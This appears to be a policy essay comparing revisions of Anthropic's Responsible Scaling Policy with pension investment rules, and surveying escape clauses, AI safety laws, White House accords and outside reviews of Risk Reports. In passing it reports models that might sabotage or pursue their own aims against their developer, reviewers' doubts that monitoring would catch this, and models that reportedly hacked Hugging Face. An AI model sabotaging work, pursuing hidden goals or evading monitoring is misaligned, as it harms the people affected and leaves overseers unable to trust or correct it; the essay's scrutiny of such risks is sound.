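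Readers can use the change log to sort the amendments by whether they made the policy looser or stricter. This sorting is a matter of judgement, and it leaves out versions 3.1 and 3.3, which mainly redefined thresholds in ways that are hard to classify.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Twice as long between scheduled tests; no fixed safety buffer | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
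| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No defence required against insiders with access to the models | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause | Risk Reports and safety roadmaps |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | More power for the Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A higher bar for the automated-research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed a full Risk Report | A duty to disclose redactions |

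Much of the loosening came with tightening elsewhere in the policy. This makes it hard to say whether a given version was weaker overall, and it would complicate any procedure that treated loosening and tightening differently.

The log also omits the removal of a promise about finances. In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training. This was the RSP's nearest equivalent to an endowment's minimum holding of easily sold assets, and the experience of CalPERS suggests it may have been one of the most useful promises in the document. By version 2.2, Anthropic had dropped the promise about finances, though it still promised to develop and rehearse procedures for pausing training and to prepare internal stakeholders for possible pauses.

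### Two amendments before the first trigger

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the first time it had moved a model up a level. It had amended the relevant parts of the policy twice in the previous two months.

The first of these amendments, version 2.1, took effect on 31 March 2025. It dropped Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained that its thresholds didn't fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

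Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, about a week before the activation. It narrowed the range of people the company had to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The ASL-3 security standard covered Anthropic's own employees and had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined in a footnote as anyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore no longer required protection against the people best placed to steal a model, though it still required robust controls against other employees.

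Anthropic called this a minor revision. It said the danger from an ASL-3 model was that large numbers of people would use it without safeguards to make weapons. It considered this more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft of the model, which few employees were capable of anyway. For models that could automate research, it said the main danger was sabotage by the model itself.

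The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single stolen copy posted online would also reach large numbers of people. Karnofsky later gave a somewhat different account, in which staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 covered sophisticated employees with authorized access, and he thought stopping them was unrealistic in the time available. The two accounts are compatible, but on the first Anthropic was correcting an error, because the threat hardly mattered, and on the second it was changing the standard to one it could meet in time.

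The old text already covered the possibility that Anthropic wouldn't be ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and they had to share the plan with the board and the Trust. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to restrict the model. Because Anthropic amended the policy first, it isn't known whether it would have needed these provisions. Even if its reasoning was sound, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting like a fund that widens its band the week before a trade falls due.

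### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its policy's commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It cited three problems that made one another worse. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

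Anthropic argued that if it stopped under those conditions, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It had considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It preferred to change the rule openly before it reached those levels, and said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

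By the standards of IPS practice, this was a better time to amend than May 2025, because Anthropic didn't yet face the decision the rule governed. Its leaders thought at the time that there was a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pressing for it since February 2025. He argued that a change at the last possible moment would send other companies a much worse signal than a principled revision made in advance.

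Anthropic's models were much closer to a lower threshold in version 2.2, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only the higher one.

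The change probably saved Anthropic little work. Crossing the lower threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It had just published a report on sabotage that covered some of the same material. But because of the amendment, Anthropic never had to decide whether its next model crossed that threshold.

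### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0 starts from the old text's goals, which included protecting models against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting something close to a pause. He added that the prospect of a pause distorted risk assessment, as he had argued about the grey zone, and that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to the policy, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

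Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety debate such questions, had come away thinking that. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't make their models safe from state-backed hackers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these statements and concluded that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's commitments.

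The two sides disagree less about the decision than about whether Anthropic had promised anything in the first place. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting the change in advance. Earlier versions of the policy provide some evidence about whether Anthropic had made a promise.

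The 2023 text mostly favours the critics. Anthropic wrote in bold type that it was committing to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. It reserved the right to update the document and make course corrections, but expected "most updates to this process to be incremental". In a footnote, it rejected the argument it would later adopt. It wrote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did, since that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom.

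Anthropic's public statements were just as firm. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, describes the RSP as a set of protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy clearly showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but few people who received such a reply would have thought the lines were provisional.

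Karnofsky's case is stronger from October 2024 onwards, when Anthropic added a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anyone who read the footnote knew the commitment was conditional. But Anthropic didn't invoke it in 2026, and by its own account the situation that would have justified doing so hadn't arisen. The text also doesn't support the view that everyone understood the goals to be out of reach. In version 2.2, published three months after Karnofsky began arguing for a different policy, Anthropic wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

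Anthropic didn't breach the RSP, because the policy had not yet required a pause and its procedure let the board amend any clause. But Anthropic did break a promise in the ordinary sense, because it had presented the pause clause as central to the policy, told a government about it, and described future changes as mostly incremental. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the definitions would change and the pause would stay. Readers after October 2024 have a weaker complaint, though they too could have expected the company to use the exit it had written into the policy.

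Karnofsky has also said he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made plans because of it. As evidence of promises, the critics have produced Hubinger's comments and Habryka's recollections. Their evidence that people made plans because of those promises is mostly general statements, for example that people chose to work at Anthropic, or stopped criticizing it, because of the RSP.

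In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but came to a mildly favourable view. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and rely on the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and because an escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

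Mowshowitz precommitted to saying publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is too early to say whether this pause will meet Mowshowitz's condition.

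The pause does show that a company can hold back without the old rule. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the measures Anthropic has taken as voluntary. The RSP had left Anthropic free to pause, and two days after the announcement, the company still listed the July version as current. A discretionary pause is like a manager's decision to buy in a crash without an instruction in the IPS. The pause may be an excellent decision, but nobody could have counted on it beforehand, and no rule determines when it ends.

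### Escape clauses that depend on competitors

Most escape clauses in safety policies cover the case where a competitor won't slow down. METR proposed wording for such a clause in 2023, when it first described this kind of policy. The companies' own versions place lighter requirements on whoever invokes them.

| Source of the clause | What has to happen first | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
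| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' work poses an unacceptable risk, and the company has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Tell staff, the board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024–2025 | A competitor passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
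| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a competitor has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, keep stronger safeguards than the competitor, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |

METR's clause would have been the hardest to invoke, because a company would have had to declare that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Few chief executives would want to sign that statement, so they would have a reason to look for safeguards first. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, now thinks the wording assumed too much. He fears that a company that made this declaration in the grey zone would only show others that commitments can be dropped as soon as they become inconvenient.

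The 2023 version of the RSP had a very narrow exception, for rare emergencies such as a rogue state about to destroy the world. Williams and Freund note how much the second version widened it. The exception in that version covers a competitor with weaker safeguards, which is close to the normal state of the industry.

OpenAI's clause is the best drafted of those the companies have used. It requires confirmation of the facts and a public announcement, and it limits how far the safeguards can fall. But that limit depends on the competitor's safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's scored 80. If a competitor released a comparable model with safeguards of 30, OpenAI could drop to 31, provided it judged that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise. If the competitor then fell to 10, OpenAI could fall to 11. Two companies with this clause couldn't drive each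 other's safeguards down, since each would have to stay above the other, but a third company with no policy could lower the limit for both.

Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This hardly counts as an escape clause, because the company did not say what event would release it or commit to announcing its release. Outsiders might therefore never learn that it was relying on the sentence.

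Anthropic reversed the direction of its clause in version 3.0. Under the old RSP, it began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. It now begins with looser safeguards and must tighten them in certain circumstances. The promises to delay cover two of these circumstances and apply to models over the automated-research threshold. A third arises when a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

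The reversal matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often. Under the old clause, the company needed evidence of a competitor's recklessness before it could relax the strict rule, so the rule stayed in place when information was lacking. The new promises to delay apply only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, or "strong evidence" that all of them are well protected, and the looser rule applies otherwise.

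The Risk Reports keep some of METR's duty to announce. If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain what it knows about its competitors, how that affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, whatever others are doing. These disclosures are a decent substitute for an alarm, but the reports come out only every three to six months.

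### Making a rule harder to loosen

The simplest fix is a notice period. Suppose Anthropic had to wait 90 days between publishing a looser rule and relying on it. Version 2.2, published by 14 May 2025, would have taken effect around 12 August, well after the ASL-3 activation. Anthropic would have had to meet the old security standard, adopt interim measures or hold the model back. A notice period would have made much less difference to version 3.0. Critics would have had three months to object before the change took effect, but the company had already spent a year on the decision and faced no pause during the wait.

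A ban on amendments near a trigger addresses the central problem but is hard to write. Strotz advised trusting people's decisions about the future when none of the dates involved is close. For a fund, "close" could mean within two percentage points of the edge of a band. An AI company can't measure its distance from a threshold as easily, and it may always be near one. Anthropic redefined its automated-research threshold in April and again in July 2026, then announced in November that it had met the threshold. A strict ban might have prevented both revisions, including the parts that made the threshold easier to check.

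A simpler rule would let the old text govern every model already in training on the day a company publishes a looser one. Similarly, under the US Constitution, a change to congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. Under such a rule, version 2.2 could not have applied to Claude Opus 4, and nobody would have had to define "near". A bad rule would bind the company for one generation of models, which is currently a matter of months. The company would still need to define when a heavily updated old model counts as a new one, preferably before anyone has a stake in the answer.

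Requiring outside consent would bring the RSP closer to an IPS, in which the people whose money is at stake approve changes. The obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already has to approve some Risk Reports. Anthropic could require the Trust's agreement to any loosening of the policy and to any change in that requirement. Otherwise the board could abolish the veto first and then loosen the policy. But the trustees might never refuse. Mowshowitz sees little reason for much confidence in the Trust, given its composition and Anthropic's record. If the trustees were unwilling to use their veto, it would only delay a loosening, though even a delay has some value.

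All these repairs depend on treating tightening and loosening differently. A company should be able to adopt a stricter rule immediately, because the harm from a few weeks of excessive caution is usually small and reversible. Anthropic already applies a mild form of this idea to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, saying it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't reach that goal. This is the right temptation to guard against, although the company is still left to judge its own motives.

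Someone then has to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic described versions 2.1 and 2.2 as minor and version 3.1 as mostly a clarification, although that version redefined a threshold. Version 3.0 removed one kind of protection and added another. Under a workable procedure, the company would put each change to a separate vote, so that a weaker safeguard couldn't pass by being bundled with a new reporting duty, and the Trust would decide which votes needed its consent.

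Stricter revision procedures also affect what a company writes into its policy. Karnofsky has said that if he had expected revisions to meet so much resistance, he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023. That is how Strotz's consistent planner reasons, promising only what he expects to do. If every clause were hard to loosen, companies would write only weak ones, and the public would lose the information that an ambitious but revisable goal provides.

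An IPS offers a way to limit that damage. CFA Institute suggests keeping the target allocation in an appendix that the investor can revise without approving a new policy. A company could divide its safety policy on the same principle, though the contents of each part would differ. Test methods and technical standards, which go out of date quickly, could sit in an appendix that executives revise as they learn. The few commitments the company wants people to rely on would sit in the main text, and changing them would require notice and outside consent. Williams and Freund suggest some that a company could probably make without much fear of regret, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability.

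## Who can enforce the rule

A company could adopt a safety policy that it can loosen only with notice and outside consent, and then ignore it. The result depends on who can find out and what they can do about it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to observe what someone did, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. Many pension funds pass this test. Outsiders can see some of what AI companies do, but until 2026 they had almost no power to punish a company for breaking its safety policy.

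### Investment rules with and without an enforcer

Nobody enforces an individual's IPS against the individual. If James and Jennifer Jensen, CFA Institute's fictional couple, panic and tell their adviser to sell everything, the adviser can remind them of the document but can't hold them to it, because it's their money. They could sue an adviser who ignored the IPS, but the adviser has no claim against them for ignoring it, because they have harmed only themselves.

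An outside manager is in a weaker position, because the limits are part of a contract with the trustees. They can check the manager's trades against the custodian bank's records, dismiss the manager and sue for losses.

Fiduciary duty adds duties of loyalty and prudence to whatever the contract requires. Loyalty means acting for the client's benefit and not one's own. Prudence means taking the care that a knowledgeable person would take in the same position, and courts judge it mainly by how someone reached a decision, not by how the decision turned out. Trustees who studied the risks of shares before buying them and then lost money in a crash have probably done their duty.

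In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) applies these duties to most private-sector pension plans. Fiduciaries must also follow the documents that govern the plan, so far as those documents are consistent with the Act. In guidance first issued in 1994, the Department of Labor treated an IPS as one of these documents if the fiduciary who appoints the plan's managers had issued it. ERISA doesn't require a plan to have an IPS, but if a plan has one, fiduciaries who depart from it take a legal risk. Fiduciaries who breach their duties must personally repay the plan's resulting losses, and plan members, other fiduciaries and the Secretary of Labor can sue them.

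A federal appeals court applied the rule in *Dardaganis v. Grace Capital* (1989). Grace Capital managed money for a fur industry pension fund and held more of it in shares than the 50% its agreement allowed. Exceeding the limit was itself a breach, so the trustees didn't have to show that the shares were a foolish purchase.

The words "so far as" matter just as much, because they limit the duty to follow the plan document. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the duty of prudence overrides a plan document, even one that tells the fiduciaries to invest in the employer's own shares. A fiduciary therefore can't defend an imprudent decision by showing that the plan document required it.

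The duty of prudence also limits what trustees can gain by amending the IPS. In the earlier example, a crash left a fund with 46% in shares, and its trustees lowered the target to 45% to avoid buying more. If ERISA covered that fund, the trustees would no longer be in breach of the IPS, but they would have to show that they had chosen the new target prudently, because that choice is an investment decision. A record of the meeting that showed twenty minutes of alarmed discussion and no analysis would be poor evidence of prudence.

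ERISA doesn't cover government plans such as CalPERS, which fall under state law, or university endowments. Even a member of a covered plan has to learn of a breach, find a lawyer and prove a loss.

### Unilever against Merrill Lynch

The trustees of Unilever's British pension fund had about £1 billion with Mercury Asset Management, then one of London's leading fund managers. From the start of 1997, their agreement set Mercury a target of beating a benchmark by one percentage point a year and a limit of falling no more than three points behind it over any four successive quarters. Merrill Lynch took over Mercury around the end of that year. By March 1998, after five quarters, the portfolio was about 10.5 points behind the benchmark, a gap worth roughly £105 million. Unilever then moved its money elsewhere.

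The trustees sued Merrill Lynch's fund management business for £130 million, and the trial opened in London in October 2001. The size of the shortfall was easy to establish, so the two sides argued mainly about what the three-point limit meant and why Mercury had missed it. Merrill argued that the figures were aims, not guarantees, and that poor results don't prove negligence. The trustees argued that Mercury had been negligent, because a competent manager with that limit would have spread its investments more widely and watched the risk more closely.

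A limit on results can become a standard for conduct, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a manager expects to beat the benchmark by one point a year, and its results typically vary around that by two points (one standard deviation). Falling three points behind the benchmark would then be two standard deviations below the expected result, which should happen in about one year in 44. If the manager takes bigger bets and its results vary by six points, it should fall that far behind in about one year in four. Nobody can guarantee the return, but an expert can examine the portfolio and testify about how much risk the manager was taking.

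Merrill settled in December 2001, more than three and a half years after the trustees dismissed it, and didn't admit liability. The terms were confidential, but press reports put the payment at about £70 million, a little over half of what the trustees had claimed. Because the case settled before the judge could rule, the court never decided whether the three-point limit was binding.

Even so, they got a good deal of money from a reluctant opponent. The contract specified a number, the shortfall could be measured reliably, and they could afford a long trial. They also clearly had the right to sue, because they were responsible for looking after the money.

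### What the law now requires of AI companies

The people a safety policy is supposed to protect have no contract with the company. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have responded by giving public officials some of the powers that Unilever's trustees had.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

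New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, removed the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%.

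The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies contain. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter commits them to write a framework and carry it out. A company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
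|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer follow its own policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code's safety chapter |
| How must it disclose changes? | Publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | As in California | Send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of changes |
| Who enforces the duty? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
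| What is the maximum fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither state requires advance notice of an amendment. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025, it wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard a week before activating ASL-3, and Anthropic could have published the change three weeks after the activation. The EU's AI Office would have seen the full text sooner, but the public might have seen only a summary.

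The state fines are small compared with the money at stake in the decisions they are supposed to influence. Suppose an AI model earns $5 billion a year. A $1 million fine equals less than two hours of that revenue, while a three-month delay could cost the company $1.25 billion. In the override model, the penalty is far below the pressure. Prosecutors might count each day or each AI model as a separate violation, which would raise the total considerably. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

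A European fine of 3% of turnover is about 11 days' sales, or €1.5 billion for a company with annual turnover of €50 billion. That would hurt, but a long delay could cost more. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which probably matters more than the fine. This power is the closest equivalent in these laws to Unilever's trustees taking their money away.

These officials can't act on a breach they don't know about, so California also protects employees who work on safety and report dangers or violations to the authorities. These employees may have the best evidence available. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives ignored concerns staff had raised about its models' cybersecurity months before those models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

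The public can't sue under SB 53 when a company breaches its framework. People who say an AI system harmed them have to use other laws. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, a nonprofit and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI under California's computer crime law. A successful suit of this kind would make carelessness expensive, but it depends on harm having already occurred, and a safety policy is supposed to constrain a company before then.

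### The reward for vague wording

A duty to follow one's own policy is only as strict as the policy's wording. Suppose one company promises to log 99% of its critical AI development and logs 97%, while another promises to log its development "as appropriate" and logs 40%. The first has broken its policy and may owe a fine, but the attorney general would struggle to show that the second has done anything wrong. The duty therefore gives companies a legal reason to prefer vague wording.

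American privacy law has already had this problem. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission has treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice. This gave the policies some force, but critics often complain that companies responded by writing long documents that promise very little. A fund manager who had followed the Unilever trial would have had a similar reason to describe the three-point limit in the next contract as an aim rather than a promise.

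AI companies can avoid the choice by keeping two documents, one for the public and one for the regulator. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its RSP. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's reply to Calvin's wider criticisms and summarizes Amodei's defence of the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

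Amodei's answer has some merit, since the threat of lawsuits would discourage ambitious promises just as strict revision procedures would. But under this arrangement, readers of the RSP can't assume that the state will enforce it. The ban on misleading statements may still apply to some of what a company writes in its RSP, though a vague or openly revisable goal is hard to prove false.

Stelling and colleagues measured how much the companies' policies commit them to. They scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded relevant quotations and their reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

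A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so existing practices could close much of the shortfall. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

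These scores rate companies' documents, not their behaviour. A careful company with a thin policy would score badly, and so would a young industry judged by methods that others have refined for decades. Stelling and colleagues looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and had to use their own judgement. Anthropic's score also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. But a law that requires companies to follow their policies can only enforce what is in the documents, so for that purpose they measured the right thing. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account.

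ERISA avoids much of this problem because it requires trustees to be prudent as well as to follow their plan documents. Trustees of a pension plan with a vague IPS, or none, still owe its members careful management. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, including security and how the company will use outside assessors, but lets the company decide how much to promise on each. The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is closer to ERISA's duty of prudence, and New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have been closer still.

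Prudence would be harder to judge at an AI company, though. A court can compare a pension trustee's conduct with what other competent trustees do, because thousands of pension plans face similar decisions and experts largely agree on the basics. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a standard based on their common practice would be too lax if all of them were careless.

### Promises to the White House

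AI companies have also made promises to the US government with no penalty for breaking them. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined a year later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what these 16 companies had done. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point only if its own public material showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers gathered evidence up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports.

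The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The safer conclusion is that outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their promises, because nobody had created a way to check. The scores don't show that the companies broke half of them. The companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Some of the firms that scored zero on securing model weights didn't develop many models. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, and a public progress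 report after six months. The report might also help show whether companies changed their behaviour or only described what they would have done anyway, which is also hard to tell with investors who write an IPS.

The Trump administration's accord of 29 September 2026 repeats some of these weaknesses. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have a team monitor them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee review the findings.

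Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quotes a sentence in the accord that leaves room to turn the steps into law later. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them.

On 3 December, the companies and the White House added dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is softer. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline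 for external auditor*).

The dates are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, just as anyone with the figures can check whether a fund has left its band. But a company that misses a date faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired specialists and gave them wide access would keep the promise, but so would one that hired a firm that had helped design the controls and asked it about only a few of them. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from strict professional standards, but the gap is clear without relying on her account.

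### Who checks a Risk Report

Anthropic began inviting outside criticism of its risk assessments before the RSP called for Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes to be very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

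METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows what a reviewer can achieve. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR objected that the survey's sample was small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response to the review.

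The October 2026 verdict concerned another danger, that a model might pursue aims of its own in a setting where it could do great harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from this was low as of July. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

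The reason for this conclusion matters more than the conclusion itself, because the main source of reassurance that Jurkovic and colleagues found is likely to disappear as Anthropic's models become more capable. Similarly, a pension consultant might find that a fund had stayed within its risk limits only because markets had been calm. The trustees would have suffered no loss, but they would be foolish to rely on the manager's controls in the next crash.

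The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's unredacted report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. Its comments led only to small changes in wording and method, and none to the conclusions.

METR has since had better terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. In the two reviews it published on 5 November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly how much is missing, though they still can't check the evidence for Anthropic's pace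 of research.

Company auditors work under an arrangement similar to that last one. If managers refuse to show an auditor some of the accounts, the auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and investors treat this as a warning. In most other ways, an auditor's position is stronger.

| | Company auditor | Pension consultant | Reviewer of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment? | The board's audit committee | The trustees | Anthropic, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval |
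| What can they examine? | Whatever the audit requires | The manager's holdings and results | Whatever Anthropic agrees to share |
| Who can cut their findings? | Nobody | Nobody at the manager's firm | Anthropic |
| Who can act on a bad verdict? | Shareholders, lenders and regulators | The trustees, who can dismiss the manager | Mostly Anthropic itself |

US law requires listed companies to be audited, and a public board licenses and inspects audit firms. Since 2002, the law has also barred auditors from designing a client's financial systems and then auditing them. Investors can sue an auditor who carelessly misses a fraud. AI safety reviewers have no agreed standards and no similar board to inspect them.

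Auditors are paid by their clients, a weakness that METR mostly avoids. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron for auditing and consulting, and approved accounts that proved badly misleading. METR took no payment for its eleven-week study. It does depend on Anthropic for access, which gives it a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back, although its published verdicts haven't been noticeably lenient.

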